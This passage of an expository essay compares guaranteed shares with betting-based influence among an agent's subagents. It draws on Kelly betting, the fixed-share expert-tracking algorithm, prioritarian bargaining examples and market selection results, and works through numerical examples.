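Another objection is that the couple shouldn't use Atlanta to make things fair. Bob could instead promise to compensate Alice if they move to California, and they could keep Boston as the fallback.

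Whether this is better for both depends on what the payment is worth to each. If Alice gains exactly as much utility as Bob gives up, their expected utilities add up to 1.28 with either fallback. Payments could divide that total differently, but no plan would be better for both than the one with Atlanta. But suppose each unit Bob gives up is worth 1.2 units to Alice. If he gives up about 0.042 whenever they move to California, and they otherwise move to Boston, his expected utility rises from 0.84 to 0.847 while Alice's stays at 0.44.

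Garrabrant accepts that a couple who could freely transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximize the sum of their utilities at that rate and compensate each other afterwards. He used the choice of where to live as his example because it is so large a decision that people may have no efficient way to compensate each other for it. The parts of one person could offer each other only influence over later decisions, which may be worth very little to a part that cares mainly about the current one.

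Compensation also doesn't stop the money pump that exploits different beliefs. A cake group that adds up utilities still pays to enter the bet and then to leave it, unless it commits itself or changes the weights as evidence comes in.

### When everyone expects less from a series of fair choices

Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, describes a problem that arises even without a trader. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The ex ante version ranks options by taking each person's expected well-being, applying a function that gives extra weight to low values, and adding up the results. If the function is the logarithm, this ranking is the same as the one given by the Nash product with equal exponents and a disagreement point of zero.

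His example has a coin toss followed by a choice. Here it is with numbers:

| | Keep things as they are | Make the change |
|---|---|---|
| After heads | Alice 1, Bob 1 | Alice 1.6, Bob 0.5 |
| After tails | Alice 1, Bob 1 | Alice 0.5, Bob 1.6 |

After either result, keeping things as they are gives a product of 1 and making the change gives 0.8, so a group that bargains after the toss never makes the change. Before the toss, a plan to make the change in both cases gives each member an expected 1.05, compared with 1 under the plan the group will follow. Gustafsson says this violates a sequential form of the Pareto principle, which rules out a plan if another feasible plan gives everyone higher expected well-being.

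The group has forgone a gain but suffered no sure loss. Whichever way the coin lands, one of them is better off than if they had made the change. Defenders of the ex ante approach can't easily dismiss the forgone gain, though, because they usually argue that their approach respects what everyone expects to be best for them. The ex post approach instead applies the function to how well off people end up, then takes the expected value. It obeys the independence axiom, but it can reject even a single gamble that everyone wants. With logarithms, the couple follows this rule if we split both Alice and Bob between possible worlds.

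A resolute group could avoid the problem by judging every plan from before the toss. Gustafsson objects that when the group carries out the plan after heads, it knowingly takes 0.5 from Bob to give Alice 0.6, though both would otherwise have had 1, which is hard to reconcile with giving priority to the worse off. Gustafsson also objects that the starting point seems arbitrary, because we could always draw the decision tree from an earlier moment. If we go back to the beginning of time, it is unclear whether people who might never have existed had any expected well-being to compare.

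His objection about priority applies to subagents that want a guaranteed share in the world they actually live in. His objection about the starting point has less force when subagents sign a real agreement, since they can judge later choices from the day they signed. Garrabrant's couple has no such date if it relies on a hypothetical agreement. If they bargain from last week, when the chance of California was 80%, they move to Atlanta. If they bargain from a time when the chance was 5%, they move to Atlanta in only about 8% of the cases where they don't go to California, so Alice and Bob can each argue for the date that suits them.

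## What guaranteed shares cost in competition

An agent that no trader can exploit may still lose out to a rival that grows faster. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and identical subagents. One lets bets decide how much influence each subagent has, and the other guarantees each subagent a share. If the first agent makes better decisions as a result, and both reinvest their earnings, the gap in wealth keeps widening until agents like the first own nearly everything.

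Someone who thinks guaranteed shares are fair can accept this argument and still worry that agents with such shares will end up with little influence. How much they should worry depends on how fast the gap grows, which we can calculate for a simple case.

### Betting on a steady coin

Take two subagents with the views of Garrabrant's narrator and Kelly. The first thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and the second thinks 10%. The first is right. The agent Kelly-bets at even odds on its pooled chance of heads, p. Its wealth grows by a factor of 2p after heads and 2(1 − p) after tails, so the logarithm of its wealth changes by an average of

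0.6 ln(2p) + 0.4 ln(2(1 − p))

per flip. The unit is the nat. An agent that is 1 nat ahead of another has about 2.7 times as much wealth.

If the agent follows only the first subagent, p is 60% and it gains 0.020 nats per flip. After 100 flips with 60 heads, $100 grows to about $749. If each subagent has a fixed share of one half, p is 35%. The agent then stakes 30% of its wealth on tails each time and loses 0.109 nats per flip, so the same 100 flips reduce $100 to about a fifth of a cent. The difference is 0.129 nats per flip, or a factor of about 400,000 in wealth after 100 flips.

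Now suppose bets decide influence. The agent's wealth is the sum of what its two subagents own, and the first started with half, so the total is always at least half of what the agent would have made by following the first subagent from the start. In this run the agent finishes with about $375.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove the general version. A market of Kelly bettors never falls more than ln(1/w) nats behind any participant, where w is that participant's starting share of the wealth. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. Bets only move wealth between participants, so if the market fell further behind, that participant would own more than all the wealth there is. With N participants who start with equal wealth, the limit is ln N, however many rounds they play. Adamskiy,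 Koolen and colleagues (2016) give this as the standard result for algorithms that combine predictions.

Fixed shares have no such limit, but small ones cost very little. The next table shows what happens if the agent holds the weaker view at a constant share:

| Share of the weaker view | Pooled chance of heads | Nats lost per flip, compared with following the first subagent | Factor behind after 100 flips |
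|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.5% | 0.00005 | 1.005 |
| 5% | 57.5% | 0.0013 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.0051 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.020 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 35% | 0.129 | about 400,000 |

The third column is 0.6 ln(0.6/p) + 0.4 ln(0.4/(1 − p)), the difference between the two growth rates. This difference rises roughly with the square of the weaker view's share, so a share ten times as large lowers the growth rate by about a hundred times as much. At a 20% share, the agent thinks the coin is fair and stops betting. Above 20%, it bets on the wrong side and its wealth shrinks. Whether an agent can keep a fixed share and still compete therefore depends mainly on the size of the share. An agent that gives the weaker view 5% would need about 10,000 flips to fall as far behind as an agent with equal shares does in 100.

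These figures assume that one of the subagents is right. If the true chance of heads were 35%, the agent with equal shares would have exactly the right belief. In the agent that lets bets decide influence, the first subagent would still gain influence, because 60% fits the results better than 10% does, and that agent would keep staking money on heads. After 100 flips, the agent with equal shares would have about 650,000 times as much money.

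An agent can reduce this risk by including more subagents. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and beliefs spread at random between 0 and 1. The market price closely followed the observed frequency of the event. After 10 successes in 15 rounds, most of the wealth belonged to bettors whose beliefs were near two thirds. A market of 100 bettors can fall behind its best member by up to a factor of 100, compared with a factor of 2 for two bettors, but this limit does not grow with the number of rounds.

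### When the coin changes

Suppose the true chance of heads drops to 10% after the first 100 flips, so that the second subagent is now right. An agent that lets bets decide influence has almost forgotten it. While the first subagent was right, each flip moved the odds between them by an average of

0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) = 0.751 nats

in the first subagent's favour. After 100 flips the second subagent is about 75 nats behind, which leaves it with less than one part in 10³² of the weight. Each flip of the changed coin moves the odds back by an average of

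0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.551 nats.

The two subagents therefore return to equal weight after about 75/0.551 ≈ 136 flips. Until then, the agent keeps betting on heads even though the coin lands tails nine times out of ten, and its wealth falls by a factor of about 30 billion.

If the second subagent's weight had never dropped below 5%, it would have been only ln 19 ≈ 2.9 nats behind. It would have caught up in 5 or 6 flips (2.9/0.551 ≈ 5.3).

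A share held at exactly 5% can't do this, because it can't grow when the second subagent starts predicting well. A floor can, but while the coin is steady it reduces the agent's growth more than a constant share does. One tails raises the second subagent's weight from 5% to about 11%, and three in a row raise it to 37%. The agent then bets on the wrong view until a few heads bring the weight back down. On average, the floor reduces growth by about 0.019 nats per flip, which is nearly all of the agent's growth, while the constant share reduces it by 0.0013.

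Smaller floors are a much better bargain:

| Floor for the second subagent | Nats lost per flip before the change | Flips needed to regain equal weight | Most that recovery can cost, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | almost 0 | about 136 | about 75 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | about 13 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 0.004 | about 8 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 0.019 | about 5 | 3.0 |

The loss before the change is roughly proportional to the floor, while the recovery time depends only on the floor's logarithm. Cutting the floor from 5% to 0.1% reduces the loss about fiftyfold and adds only seven or eight flips to the recovery.

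The best floor depends on how often the coin changes. If it changes after 100 flips, an agent loses about 5 nats in total with a floor of either 1% or 5%. If it changes after 1,000 flips, the agent loses about 22 nats with a 5% floor and about 7 with a 0.1% floor. An agent with no floor would be about 750 nats behind and would need more than 1,300 flips to recover. Competition in a changing world therefore favours agents that keep some weight on views that have done badly.

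### The fixed-share algorithm

Computer scientists studied this problem as one of combining advice. An "expert" is any source of predictions, and a learner gives each expert a weight, just as an agent does with its subagents. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, wanted a learner that does nearly as well as someone who knew in advance which expert to follow in each stretch of time. Their fixed-share algorithm, which they first presented in 1995, works as follows:

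1. The learner averages the experts' predictions using their current weights.
2. Once it sees the outcome, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, treating each expert as a hypothesis.
3. It takes a small fraction α of every expert's weight and divides the total equally among all N experts.

If an expert has weight vᵢ after the second step, its weight for the next round is

(1 − α)vᵢ + α/N.

No expert's weight can fall below α/N. With two experts and an α of 1%, for example, each always has at least 0.5% of the weight. The third step moves weight from recent winners to recent losers, as in half-Kelly betting, but the amount can be very small.

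Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, give a simple version of the guarantee. Compare the learner with any sequence that divides t rounds into m blocks and follows a single expert within each block. The learner falls behind that sequence by at most

m ln N − (m − 1) ln α − (t − m) ln(1 − α)

nats. The first term is the cost of not knowing which expert to follow in each block. The other two are the cost of not knowing when to switch. Koolen and de Rooij show that the same guarantee applies to investment, with the return on each investment taking the place of the probability an expert gave to the outcome. We can therefore apply it to Kelly betting.

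When two subagents predict 200 flips of a coin that changes halfway through, the best α for the guarantee is one switch in 199 opportunities, or about 0.5%. The learner then falls at most 7.7 nats behind someone who followed the right subagent in each half. In a typical run, an agent that updates without sharing is about 56 nats behind after the 200 flips and has not yet recovered.

A poor choice of α weakens the guarantee. If α is 10%, which gives each subagent a floor of 5%, the limit for the same 200 flips rises to about 24.5 nats. Most of that comes from the 198 times the learner allowed for a switch that did not happen.

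*Tracking the Best Linear Predictor* (Herbster and Warmuth, 2001) describes a method closer to a strict floor. After each round, the learner moves its weights to the nearest point in a permitted region. If that region excludes weights below 1%, this step changes the weights only when an expert would otherwise fall below 1%, whereas fixed share redistributes weight every round.

### Choosing how much to share, and with whom

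Fixed share requires someone to choose α in advance, and sharing keeps adding loss even if the experts never change places again. Koolen and de Rooij describe several remedies. The learner can lower α over time, to roughly 1/t in round t, which adds about ln t nats of loss for each switch. If α falls quickly enough, the learner keeps some probability on there being no more switches, and the total loss from sharing stops growing after the last switch. The learner can also estimate α from the data. An algorithm by Volf and Willems does this with at most ln 2 + ½ ln t nats of extra loss, or about 3.3 nats for 200 flips.

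*Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) runs a grid of rates side by side instead of choosing one. In each round, the learner chooses to play safe, follow an outside prediction or do the opposite of it. A higher-level algorithm combines the versions with different rates. Competing with all of them at once slightly increases the learner's loss.

Dividing the shared weight equally may also be wasteful. If an agent has a thousand subagents but only two ever predict well, most of the subsidy goes to the other 998. Bousquet and Warmuth addressed this in 2002 by returning weight to experts that had done well in the past. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, give the order of the unavoidable cost for k switches among m experts out of N, over T rounds:

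m ln(N/m) + k ln m + k ln(T/k).

The first term is for identifying the useful experts, the second for choosing among them at each switch, and the third for locating the switches. With 20 switches between two experts out of a thousand, the first two terms total about 26 nats, compared with about 145 nats for choosing from all thousand in each of the 21 blocks. An agent can therefore greatly reduce this total by remembering which of its subagents were once right.

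Assos and colleagues also show that this improvement can be hard to achieve when the learner chooses from a continuous range, such as all the ways of dividing money between many investments. For one important class of problems, known fast algorithms have to start learning again after each switch. If a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly is true, no fast algorithm can take full advantage of the best choice repeatedly returning to the same two points.

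*Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) uses a neural network to set how much weight to redistribute after each round and which experts receive it. The network doesn't make the predictions itself. The more of the redistributed weight an expert receives, the smaller the penalty for switching to it, so correctly identifying which experts will do well next reduces the penalty. In Hu's simulations, this method had the lowest average loss in all seven kinds of changing environment. It also did best on a dataset of household electricity use, but Hu presents that result as a reproducible check and doesn't claim a broad advantage in real applications.

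*Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* (2026) extends the idea to games with several moves, and *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) shows how an algorithm designed for sudden switches can also follow gradual changes.

### A floor as good updating

A defender of betting can accept the coin example but deny that it supports guaranteed shares. The agent that took 136 flips to recover used Bayes' rule correctly, but its prior ruled out any change in which subagent was right. If it had considered a change possible, Bayes' rule would have kept some weight on the second subagent.

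Koolen and de Rooij show that fixed share is this kind of Bayesian updating. Its prior is that one expert is right at the start, and that before each later round there is a probability α that the right expert is redrawn at random from all N. Otherwise, the right expert stays the same. An agent that updates this prior by Bayes' rule gets the same weights as the fixed-share algorithm. No expert's weight for the next round falls below α/N because, whatever has happened so far, there is always that much chance that a redraw will pick that expert.

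We get ordinary updating about which subagent is right if α is zero, and constant equal shares if α is one. The agent that lost almost all its money on the steady coin was therefore betting as if a new random draw before every flip decided which subagent was right. On this view, its mistake was a false belief about how often the world changes.

An agent with such a prior still maximizes expected utility, so this kind of floor doesn't require giving up the independence axiom. Koolen and de Rooij use the prior to design algorithms rather than to express belief, and they prove their guarantees for every possible sequence of outcomes. Someone who doubts that the world follows any such prior can still adopt the floor as insurance.

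The Bayesian argument supports a floor only as large as the evidence warrants. To give each of two subagents a floor of 20%, the agent would need to expect a new draw before 40% of all flips. An agent that learns the switching rate will also lower the floor if the world stays stable. A subagent that wants its share as a matter of fairness would object, since its claim does not depend on how likely it is to be right again. The size of the floor, and whether it shrinks after a long stable period, can therefore show why an agent keeps it.

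Beygelzimer and colleagues found that cautious betting can have an effect similar to expecting the true probability to change. They simulated 100 bettors who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount. Wealth stayed more evenly spread than it does among full Kelly bettors, and the market price gave more weight to recent results. A result from 17 rounds earlier counted about half as much as the latest one. The true probability never changed in this simulation, so the extra sensitivity only made the price less accurate.

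### When competition punishes guaranteed shares

The "market selection hypothesis" in economics is that markets eliminate people with inaccurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that it holds in complete markets, other things being equal. Among equally patient consumers, the market favours those who use Bayes' rule and whose priors include the truth. Which of these survive also depends on the size of their parameter space, the range of possible models that each has to learn about. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) largely confirms the hypothesis in a model whose investors also learn in different ways. But Blume and Easley show that it can fail in incomplete markets, where people can't bet on everything they disagree about. It also fails in the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity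 and Wealth Inequality* (2020), where people die and new people keep entering the market. Those with accurate beliefs die before they have time to profit from them, and prices reflect the views of people who were right in the past.

The danger of guaranteed shares to an agent depends first on how often it makes bets that resolve. On the steady coin, an agent with equal shares falls behind by another factor of two about every five flips, while an agent that holds the weaker view at 5% does so about every 540. At one flip a year, that would be about five years for the first agent and 540 for the second. If subagents disagree only about things the agent will never observe, they can have any shares without causing the agent to lose a bet.

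The agent must also reinvest its gains. Suppose it instead receives a fresh $100 before each flip and sets aside whatever is left afterwards. Following the first subagent then earns an average of $4 per flip, while equal shares lose an average of $6. After 100 flips, the gap is about $1,000, but the agent with equal shares still has about $9,400 of the $10,000 it received.

Finally, the agent must have rivals that can take something from it. The farmer whose subagents bargain only after each forecast has a slightly smaller harvest on average than she could have had. She may eventually lose the farm if her neighbours can use their larger harvests to outbid her for land, but if she grows food only for herself, she just eats a little less. Rivals with the same guarantees would not outgrow her either, so a group of agents could keep guarantees that lower their average returns as long as no agent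 without them could enter the competition.

A guaranteed budget for a goal has a different cost from a guaranteed say over beliefs. Suppose the agent bets only on the first subagent's view, but after each flip the second subagent spends 1% of the agent's wealth on something it enjoys. The agent's predictions are as good as they could be, yet it falls behind by 0.010 nats per flip, nearly eight times what it would lose by giving the weaker view a fixed 5% weight. Blume and Easley's result requires consumers to be equally patient because people who spend more of their wealth can disappear from the market even if their beliefs are accurate. An agent under strong competitive pressure may therefore lose less by giving a subagent a say over its beliefs than by funding the subagent's goal.
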